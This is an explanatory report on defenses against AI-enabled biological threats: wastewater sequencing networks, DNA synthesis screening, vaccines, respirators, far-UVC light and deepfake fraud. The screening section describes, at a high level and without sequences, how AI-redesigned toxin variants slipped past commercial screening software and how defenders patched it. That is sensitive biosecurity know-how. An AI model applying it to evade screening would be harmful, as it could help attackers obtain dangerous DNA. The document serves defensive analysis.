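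The CDC's budget request would also pay for developing and deploying Biothreat Radar, including metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes making sequencing the center of that program, at a cost of up to $100 million a year. At the middle dataset's price, $100 million would pay for only about 13 sites able to find a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01%, or about 50 at the cheapest dataset's price. Cheaper sequencing would raise both numbers.

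New technologies have forced the Department of Homeland Security to rethink how it detects biological agents, its officials said in September (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* reports that the department is testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway and considering further tests in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

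The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA, 2025) announced a program to develop wastewater monitoring for emerging pathogens. Researchers in China's Gansu province used metagenomic sequencing on wastewater between 2024 and 2026. These projects show that the method has spread beyond the US, but research projects may sample only for a limited time, which is not enough for an early-warning system that has to keep running.

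### What the networks have found

CASPER has found real outbreaks of known diseases. One of its first measles detections apparently came from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio (2026) reported 21 measles detections by March, but noted that nobody had yet counted the cases the network missed. Without that count, we cannot say how reliably it finds a single case. The single-case detection is consistent with the estimates for SARS-CoV-2, because viruses enter sewage in very different amounts and a known virus takes fewer reads to identify.

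An earlier version of the CASPER paper, from March 2026, also lists West Nile virus and H5N1 bird flu, which the network detected during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle. The network's fastest result so far came in March, when a laboratory notified a local health partner about measles seven days after collecting the sample. SecureBio thinks five days is achievable, and eventually three with a large investment.

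None of these detections involved a new human virus or a deliberate attack. They are good evidence that the laboratory steps work and that sequencing can reveal unexpected viruses, but weaker evidence that officials would recognize a new threat and act on it within days.

Some of the best evidence that sewage testing can give early warning comes from tests specifically for measles. In Mesa County, Colorado, tests detected the virus in August 2025, about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. In Oregon, researchers later tested preserved sewage from a 30-case outbreak and found measles in samples taken about ten weeks before the first reported cases. Both results are encouraging, but the testers knew which virus to look for.

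### What AI adds to surveillance

AI is most clearly useful for the part of the work that software already does. SecureBio's programs flag a tiny fraction of reads for a person to examine, but as the number of reads grew, even that fraction threatened to overwhelm its experts. SecureBio now gives the flagged reads to frontier models, along with a database search tool and instructions for judging them. The models handle the clear cases, which has reduced human review by about 80%.

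If human review were the only limit, the same experts could then handle five times as many reads. By the formula for days gained, that would bring detection forward by 2.3 doubling times, or about a week if infections double every three days. In practice, SecureBio would also have to pay for five times as much sequencing. Its update does not give the rate at which the models dismiss reads that an expert would have investigated. Even a low rate could matter, because a new virus may produce very few reads at first.

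*METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater. Such a model learns the patterns of ordinary sewage, so it could help to spot sequences that do not fit them, or to sort the many sequences that match no known organism. An unusual sequence is not necessarily dangerous, though, because sewage contains many harmless organisms that scientists have never described.

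In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security opened a competition with prizes of up to $999,990 for algorithms that can find signs of a threat in metagenomic data. Better algorithms will help only with samples already collected, and they do not shorten the time it takes to transport or sequence them.

### False alarms and slow-spreading agents

When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even if the system is accurate. If 27 sites each send one sample a week, and 1% of harmless samples cause an alarm, there will be about 14 false alarms a year. If real attacks come less than once a decade, officials would investigate well over a hundred false alarms for each real one, and they might stop taking the alarms seriously.

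Confirming a result by a second method removes errors made in the laboratory. It helps less when the suspicious material really is in the sewage but has an innocent source, because the second test would find the same material again. For example, researchers often use parts of HIV in tools that move genes into cells, and Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of their apparent HIV reads came from such tools.

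In November 2025, CASPER detected mumps downstream from an international airport. The sequence did not match the strains then circulating or the vaccine used in the US, but it exactly matched a vaccine used abroad, so it probably came from someone who had flown in soon after vaccination. Analysts could identify it because the vaccine's sequence was known. If a harmless laboratory construct is missing from the databases, they may have to contact nearby laboratories before they can dismiss it.

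Slow-spreading agents are harder to detect by their growth. Infections that double every three days multiply fivefold in a week, which stands out, but infections that double every three months grow by only about 5% a week, which an ordinary change in rainfall could hide. A system that looks for growth might need many months of data to notice them. A slow virus with obvious signs of engineering would be easier to find, if enough of it reached the sewage.

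Wastewater sequencing might miss some attacks. Hepatitis C and herpes simplex type 1, both common, were among the long-lasting infections that produced no reads in some of the wastewater studies. An attacker's virus with similar properties could infect many people without appearing in the data. SecureBio has started to study monitoring of the blood supply, which might reveal some of these infections. Agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, never produce the exponential growth that the method is designed to detect.

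### Comparing the two timelines

Leading AI models had outscored experts on written tests by 2025. At the end of that year, the metagenomic surveillance network CASPER covered about one American in 25. By this comparison, AI was ahead of surveillance, but a high test score does not make an attack possible, so the comparison exaggerates how late the defense is.

The offensive and defensive timelines cannot yet be compared, because the formula for W needs the date when attackers can use the capability and the available evidence does not establish it. The best trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but later models may be considerably more helpful. Experts might have been able to use the capability earlier than novices, perhaps without any public sign. For attackers who need AI's help, the window may not have opened yet, or it may have been open for months.

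The defense has no clear completion date either. Unlike a software patch, which protects only the computer that has it, an alert from one city can warn the whole world. Surveillance might be useful long before it covers most people, especially if its sites are in cities where travelers arrive. If infections were spread evenly across a country, a few sites would detect them about as early as many sites of the same quality. But real outbreaks start in one place, and a small network cannot detect them until they reach its sites. A network that covers 4% of one country and takes at least seven days to return results falls short of what a fast pandemic would require.

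It makes sense to build the network before the date of AI uplift is clear, because surveillance also helps with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Checks on DNA orders could stop some attacks before they begin, whereas surveillance helps only after people have been infected, and only if someone acts on what it detects. In Colorado, health officials traced 225 contacts of the first two measles patients and found five more cases. For a new virus, the days gained would matter only if people could use them to get vaccines, respirators or cleaner indoor air. The Oregon outbreak took 15 weeks to stop after the first confirmed case, and the ten weeks of warning in its sewage were discovered only afterwards.

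## DNA synthesis screening and the 2025 test with AI-designed proteins

Checking DNA orders offers an earlier chance to stop an attack than testing sewage does. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that build, or *synthesize*, it from a sequence the customer sends. *Synthesis screening* means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before making the DNA. The same checks apply to RNA. DNA and RNA are both *nucleic acids*, and their individual letters are called *nucleotides*.

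AI can design a harmful protein, but the design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) therefore calls synthesis a choke point. The study found that AI-designed proteins could get past the screening software that DNA synthesis companies were using. It also describes how defenders fixed most of the weakness before making it public.

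### How a company screens an order

Software first compares the order with databases of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the software also works out which protein the DNA would produce and checks that too (*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*). The company separately checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

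When an order produces a match, a person looks into the customer and the intended use, then decides whether the company should make the DNA. A match does not block the order automatically, because vaccine researchers and others have good reasons to buy parts of dangerous viruses.

Screening costs money and delays some orders. Gammack, who wrote *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a DNA company that sometimes turns away revenue because of screening. A competitor that skips the checks may win the order instead.

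### Why software can miss a redesigned protein

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI design tools can search for such alternatives. Software that compares chains may miss the similarity in shape, much as a plagiarism checker that looks for copied phrases can miss a paraphrase.

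Screeners could flag weaker matches, but they would also flag more harmless proteins. The more an attacker's design differs from the natural protein, the less likely it is to work. The danger of this weakness depends on whether AI can design a protein different enough to escape the software but similar enough to keep its function.

### What the study found

In a small test that began the project, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker to generate alternative versions of ricin, a plant toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025).

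The full study used open-source AI tools to design more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and tested them on four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The variants came from 72 natural proteins, according to TMCnet's *AI Slips Past DNA Filters, Reveals “Zero-Day” in Biosecurity*. The systems' original software could not reliably detect the variants.

The researchers and companies then developed updates that greatly improved detection. The highest-risk variants were those that computer predictions rated most likely to keep the original protein's function. About 3% of these still escaped detection, according to TMCnet, a technology blog and not a strong source for a scientific result.

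The researchers did not test that function in living organisms, so nobody knows how many of the 3% would do any harm. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory follow-up that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. The results suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. That is reassuring about the tools in the experiment, but better tools could make such a protein.

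The 3% also doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. Someone who submitted one high-risk variant without knowing which ones escape detection would have about a 97% chance of being flagged, and a flagged order can lead to questions from the company or the police. A list of variants that had passed screening would remove much of that risk.

### Two years from discovery to publication

The researchers handled the weakness much like a software flaw, giving private notice before they published.

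| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Horvitz begins the project |
| October 2023 | First test with four companies; researchers bring their paper to a workshop on AI safety |
| October 27, 2023 | Date of the first technical report |
| December 2024 | Preprint describes the repair effort |
| October 2, 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |
| July 13, 2026 | The team publishes a harder test of the updated software |

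Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the paper at the October 2023 workshop at the University of Washington and advised the researchers not to distribute it, The Tech reports. Several companies and organizations joined the effort that followed. The team first described it publicly in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, about 14 months after the first test. The *Science* paper came almost two years after that test.

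Software maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. A longer delay makes sense here because attackers could still use a list of designs that escape screening wherever companies had not updated. But the delay also left screening companies outside the group unaware of the problem unless someone had told them privately.

Microsoft says the project also led to a modified form of peer review. For the 2026 test, the team withheld the sequences and the record of which ones each tool flagged. Researchers who want to check the results can request access to this data through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that works on screening.

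Defenders seem to have done well. The window had mostly closed for companies with the updated software by the time the public learned the details, and nobody has reported an attack that used the weakness. But the design tools were open-source, so anyone with the skill to use them had access from the start, and the window may have opened before Horvitz thought to look for it. An order that evaded screening would also have looked like any other, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence against a successful attack than against an attempt.

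The repair was also easier to deploy than most software patches, because a few screening tools check orders from a great many customers.

### A harder test in 2026

The *Science* study screened whole proteins, but policymakers also worry that someone might divide a dangerous sequence among several orders. The July 2026 test measured whether the four updated tools could recognize AI-redesigned proteins from short pieces. It used 5,505 sequences that were probably functional and dangerous, including the natural originals, and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. Cutting these into pieces of eight different lengths produced roughly 870,000 fragments.

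A tool that flags everything would catch every dangerous order, so the researchers scored the tools with a measure that also counts false alarms, the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If TP is the number of dangerous sequences flagged, FN the number of dangerous sequences missed, TN the number of harmless sequences passed and FP the number of harmless sequences flagged, then

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

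A perfect tool has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC of about 0. A tool that correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 dangerous sequences and 900 of 1,000 harmless ones has an MCC of (810,000 − 10,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.8. If it gets only 750 of each right, its MCC is 0.5.

Two of the four tools worked well without further changes on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length that American policy asks companies to screen. A third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Even so, scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a DNA company's protection depends a good deal on which tool it chooses.

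The test was easier than it looks because the researchers used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged before they were cut up. The results show that cutting up a recognizable design usually does not hide it, but they reveal little about designs that the tools had missed when whole. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA, so they had reason to present the tools favorably, although they did publish the tools' weaknesses.

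Biosecurity funders are less confident about the next few years. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) describe the view of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They say that new laboratory techniques make screening only gene-length orders inadequate, and that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate unless companies update them. Although they have championed screening, they would consider giving it a lower priority if it became much less reliable.

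### Proteins with no known relative

All these updates still rely on some resemblance to a known threat. The 2026 study concludes that existing screening tools would be useless against a working AI-designed toxin with almost no similarity to any natural one. Current design tools seem largely unable to produce such a toxin.

The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible proteins to work, and a model can learn those limits. It proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are simpler to define than those of a whole pathogen. For a long sequence, software can predict the protein's folded shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. A short fragment may contain too little information for that, so the screener would probably need to know what else the customer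 had ordered.

As of July 2026, nobody had a function-based screening system ready for use. American rules were nevertheless due to start requiring companies on October 13 to catch sequences based on what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

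### Who has to screen

The White House replaced those rules on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must verify its customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The supplier could use those records to recheck old orders when its software improves.

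The 2024 framework largely relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

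Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president could revise the policy.

The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market. In January, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and NTI is urging Congress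 to combine the two in its next session. California has considered similar requirements.

The UK, the EU and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding obligations as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states then had to negotiate. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers.

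Partial coverage weakens screening because an attacker can choose the supplier. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed such a test, an attacker who picked a company at random would face effective screening 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

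Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could let customers bypass the supplier entirely. The new American policy requires machines bought with federal research money to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free screening software that can run with such machines, so cost need not be a major obstacle.

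But the policy applies only to new machines. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy merely encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

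## Vaccines, respirators and clean indoor air

If a dangerous order gets past screening and a new virus starts to spread, the usual defense is a vaccine. AI can speed up vaccine design, but a vaccine protects nobody until companies have made, tested and delivered it. Those steps depend on factories, volunteers and the human immune system, so biological defense may lag behind attack even when both sides have equally good AI.

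### Where the 326 days went

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 on January 11, 2020. Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech 326 days later, on December 2. It was the first vaccine authorized on the results of a large trial, although Russia had approved one in August without such a trial. The US authorized Moderna's vaccine 16 days after the British decision.

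| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the sequence to first volunteer | 103 days | 65 days |
| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 95 days | 133 days |
| Start of the large trial to first result | 105 days | 112 days |
| First result to authorization | 23 days | 32 days |
| Total | 326 days | 342 days |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. If AI had produced the same design instantly, the whole development process would have been less than half a percent shorter. Design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI could matter much more for a virus like HIV, which still has no working vaccine.

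AI might also shorten other stages, for instance by predicting manufacturing problems, choosing trial sites where infections are about to rise, or preparing the documents that regulators need. But researchers must still wait weeks for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and in the large trial they must also wait for people to fall ill. Suppose 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and 0.2% of them fall ill each month. That group would have 30 cases a month, so reaching 90 would take three months. Only more volunteers or more infections would shorten the wait.

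Manufacturing doesn't appear in the table because companies began mass production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Distribution came mostly after authorization. A year after the British decision, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which CEPI promotes and the G7 governments have endorsed, aims to deliver safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a pandemic threat. This means doing as much of the work as possible in advance. Scientists study whole families of viruses, so that research on one virus speeds up work on its relatives. Manufacturers keep vaccine *platforms* ready. These are standard production methods in which only the part specific to the virus changes. Laboratories, trial sites and regulators agree how they will work together, and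 rehearse. CEPI held one such rehearsal in Seoul in February 2026.

The 100 Days Mission's target was still out of reach in many areas in January 2026, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, found that most candidate products were stuck in Phase 1, the first small trials in people. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) also shows falling research funding for most pathogens and heavy reliance on American money.

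A real test came in May, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus. On day 100, August 25, no vaccine was authorized, but two candidates were in Phase 1 trials. The first volunteers had received Oxford's vaccine within 12 weeks and Moderna's within 13. Oxford's type of vaccine had taken twice as long to reach that stage in the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. The Serum Institute of India had made trial doses two weeks after receiving the materials.

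Other steps were slower. CEPI reports that laboratories had useful blood samples from survivors but lost time arranging to move them across borders. AI can do little about delays caused by missing export agreements. Bundibugyo was also a fairly favorable test, since researchers had worked on related viruses for more than a decade. A virus from a neglected family could easily take longer.

Lack of funding is another obstacle. IPPS says budget cuts and the closure of major American programs have disrupted the development of vaccines, treatments and tests. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. CEPI launched a strategy in February 2026 to invest in virus families, platforms and networks, but by August it was appealing for money to avoid delays to the next Bundibugyo trials.

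### A hundred days of growth

Even a vaccine that arrived on day 100 might come too late. If infections double every five days, 100 uninterrupted days contain 20 doublings, and

**2²⁰ = 1,048,576**

so one infection becomes about a million. If an attacker infected 100 people at the start, the same arithmetic would give 100 million.

Real epidemics don't grow like this for long. Infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune, and frightened people stay at home. Governments close schools and restrict travel, and some early clusters die out by chance. But a very contagious virus can still infect a large part of the population in that time. The biologist Kevin Esvelt notes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that the omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021. He expects a virus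 released in several airports at once to spread considerably faster.

Slowing the spread makes a huge difference. If infections doubled every ten days, 100 days would contain only ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth. To stop growth entirely, a defense has to bring the number of people each patient infects below one. If that number is *R* without the defense, the share of transmission it must block is more than

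**1 − 1/R**

To stop an outbreak from growing, measures must prevent 60% of transmission for a virus with an R of 2.5, meaning each case would otherwise infect 2.5 people on average. For measles, with an R of around 15 among people without immunity, they must prevent 93%. Respirators, filters and ultraviolet light can reduce transmission even if nobody knows the pathogen in advance, so people could put them in place before an attack.

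### Respirators

A *respirator* seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes. The disposable N95 is the most familiar American type. An *elastomeric respirator* has a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters and tends to leak less around the edges. A *powered respirator* uses a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air to the wearer. Some models work with a beard, but they cost more and can be very loud.

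In 2022, the U.S. national stockpile held about 540 million N95s for some 50 million essential workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. If each worker used one a day, they would have lasted less than 11 days. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, N95s were so scarce that the CDC reserved them for health workers. It did not extend its N95 recommendation to other workplaces until May 2021, according to Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues.

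An elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $40 and can last for thousands of shifts. Stockpiling them takes about 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s. The masks often keep for ten years in storage and the filters for five. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the US would need 58 million of these respirators to protect its essential workers for 150 days. At those prices, they would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion.

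The evidence that elastomeric respirators protect better comes mainly from models and leakage measurements. At a meeting described by Walker and colleagues, an expert presented models in which a well-fitted N95 was enough in most situations, but not when people shared a workspace for long periods. Elastomeric respirators protected workers in more of these situations. ALLFED, a group that studies how societies could survive global catastrophes, considers N95s insufficient for indoor workers if a virus is as contagious as measles.

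We can't tell from these results how many infections a national stockpile would prevent. Workers take respirators off to eat, and they can catch the virus at home. In a 2021 survey, about half of health workers preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s, and the most common complaint about the elastomeric type was that it made communication difficult. Unlike a hospital, a food warehouse probably has no staff who can check that respirators fit.

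### Filters and ultraviolet light

Clean indoor air protects people even if they wear no protection. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and HEPA filters remove fine particles from the air already in the room. *Far-ultraviolet light* (far-UVC), with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 230 nanometers, kills microbes in the air and on surfaces. The outermost layer of skin and the eye's tear film absorb most of it, so lamps can shine on people in the room. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet light is more dangerous to skin and eyes, so people usually confine it to a closed device or the space near the ceiling.

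Air cleaners and far-UVC light have performed very well in engineering tests. *Interventions used to reduce infectious aerosol concentrations in hospitals* reviews a hospital test in which two air cleaners helped clear 99% of test smoke from a patient's room in 5.5 minutes. If the air mixes evenly and the room gets *n* complete changes of air an hour, the share of smoke left after *t* hours is e^(−nt), so this result implies about 50 changes an hour, compared with a little over 20 in an aircraft cabin. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the effect of far-UVC was equivalent to 35 to 184 changes an hour for bacteria and 1,480 for a virus.

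Results in occupied buildings are much weaker. The table shows the infection rate or risk with the devices divided by the rate or risk without them. The first row comes from *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools*, the second from *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from Kristensen and colleagues.

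| Field test | Infections counted | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPA filters in two Swiss school classes | Respiratory | 0.73 | 0.44 to 1.18 |
| Conventional ultraviolet in common areas of four Australian care homes | Respiratory | 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.09 |
| Far-UVC in common rooms of one Danish care home | Several kinds, treated in hospital | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms of another | Several kinds, treated in hospital | 0.69 | 0.23 to 2.07 |

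The 88% reduction in the third row is hard to believe. Only one care home had that arrangement, and it wasn't assigned at random. The home with lamps in more places did worse, and the infection count included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one researcher worked for the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and acknowledge most of these problems.

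The Australian trial was randomized and lasted 110 weeks, but it was designed to detect a 50% reduction in infections. An unplanned analysis found 12.2% fewer infections a week with the ultraviolet devices, so a small benefit is plausible. *Cluster randomized controlled trial (RCT) of Air Filtration to prevent Respiratory Infections* describes the largest trial of filters, which randomly assigned 90 care homes, 43 of them to receive HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* reports no evidence that the filters reduced infections.

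Devices that clean the air well have prevented few infections in care homes, possibly because residents need close physical help and so breathe in a virus before it reaches the filter, or catch it by touch. People also turn devices off, and Kristensen and colleagues found some of their lamps unplugged. Care homes are a demanding test, and clean air might prevent more infections in an office, but there is little evidence from other buildings. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* found 62 publications, of which only five were intervention studies.

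Far-UVC could in principle protect people talking face to face, but the light would have to be much stronger. Esvelt estimates that it would take about 1 millijoule per square centimeter every second, or 28,800 over an eight-hour day. The American guideline limits skin exposure to 478 a day, and the Danish lamps stayed within an international limit of 23. He suggests lamps that switch to full strength only when someone speaks or coughs. Small studies in people and animals found little harm at doses well above the limits, but long-term exposure needs more research. The lamps can also produce ozone.

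The lamps are expensive too. In 2022, Esvelt put the price at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. He also estimates that infectious diseases cost the US economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. A 9% reduction, as in the Australian trial, would save $180 per worker. Prices may have fallen since, but his expectation that employers will pay for the lamps depends on either a much larger effect or a much lower price.

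Far-UVC coverage is probably tiny, and companies have little reason to pay for the trials that might change this. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, in Works in Progress, explains that competitors would benefit from a successful trial without sharing its cost. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a randomized trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, but the results do not seem to be out yet.

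### Esvelt's "Delay, Detect, Defend"

Esvelt's plan combines these defenses with earlier ones. *Delay* means keeping dangerous knowledge and DNA from attackers, through synthesis screening and a treaty against experiments to identify viruses that could cause pandemics. *Detect* means using metagenomic sequencing for early warning. *Defend* means preventing infection, because he thinks that vaccines will arrive too late and that a capable attacker could design a virus to evade them. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio and an organization that develops screening software, so he has a professional stake in the first two parts.

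For defense, he would first protect the workers who provide food, water, power, health care and law enforcement. He argues that if they stay safe and keep working, society can survive even a very deadly pandemic while other people stay at home. He wants powered respirators comfortable enough to wear all day and reliable enough that workers trust them, though nobody had developed such equipment when he wrote. He estimates that equipping a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. For the US, that is up to about $15 billion if he means per worker and $100 billion if he means per resident.

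Existing elastomeric respirators would cost far less, but most would probably expire unused. The Federation of American Scientists cites a historical estimate of a 4 to 11% chance of another pandemic in 20 years. Over a mask's ten-year storage life, the chance is only about 2 to 6%, excluding deliberate attacks. The purchase still looks reasonable. CEPI estimates that COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. At a 2% chance of a similar loss, the American stockpile would pay for itself by preventing less than 1% of that loss.

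Compliance is a more serious objection. Stockpiled masks are useful only if workers receive them in time, can get them to fit and are willing to come to work. Federal rules normally require medical evaluations and other steps before employers hand out masks, which could slow distribution in an emergency unless regulators relax the rules in advance. Many American states have already thrown out expired supplies from 2020.

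Respirators also compete with other health needs, since money spent on masks for a future pandemic can't be used to treat patients today. Walker and colleagues note that the national stockpile has traditionally held vaccines and treatments with no commercial alternative, and that the extra money that once paid for protective equipment is gone. Cleaner indoor air might avoid this trade-off because it could also prevent ordinary colds and flu, but the care home trials give little reason to expect large savings yet.

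### What could be ready before AI uplift

Nobody knows when AI will make biological attacks much easier, so it helps to separate defenses that need only money from those that still need research. Elastomeric respirators are already on sale. Walker and colleagues recommend first buying 200,000 for about $10 million, enough for many of the frontline hospital workers most at risk in the first months of a severe outbreak. Covering 58 million people would take longer, but would mainly require manufacturing and distribution.

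HEPA filters are also on sale, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on them to stop a pandemic. Far-UVC still needs successful randomized trials, cheaper lamps and probably higher exposure limits, so it is unlikely to cover most shared buildings within a few years. Vaccine platforms can be ready in advance, but the large trial can only start after the virus appears.

A respirator stockpile would therefore be the quickest of these defenses to put in place, but it would mainly protect essential workers. Everyone else would still depend on early warning and on being able to stay home until a vaccine arrived.

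## Deepfakes and the tools that detect them

The most obvious defense against *deepfakes*, AI-made images, video or sound that pass for genuine, is software that detects them. Because this software is trained on old fakes, it is much worse at catching new kinds than a respirator is at filtering out new viruses.

### The Arup fraud and the official losses

In January 2024 the British engineering firm Arup told Hong Kong police about a fraud that had cost it HK$200 million ($25.6 million). An employee in its Hong Kong office had received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that the fake officer then asked for 15 transfers to five local bank accounts during a video call. Other colleagues on the call were also fake. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but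 made the transfers, and learned of the fraud only after checking with the company. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that all 15 payments had gone through before police heard about the case.

We can be fairly sure that the criminals used AI here, because Arup itself confirmed "fake voices and images", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. National totals are much less certain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints in which people reported something related to AI, and 2025 is the first year with such a count:

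| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

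In *business email compromise*, a criminal tricks a company into paying them, often by posing as an executive or supplier, so this category is the closest to the Arup case. Romance and similar fraud includes "distress" calls, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls.

These figures could be too high or too low, because victims may blame AI for an ordinary lie or not notice that a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI thinks the gap between AI-related and total investment losses suggests that many victims don't realize AI was involved, but there would also be a gap if most investment fraud still didn't use AI. The total also includes losses to AI-written text, so reported losses to fake voices and video must be less than $893 million.

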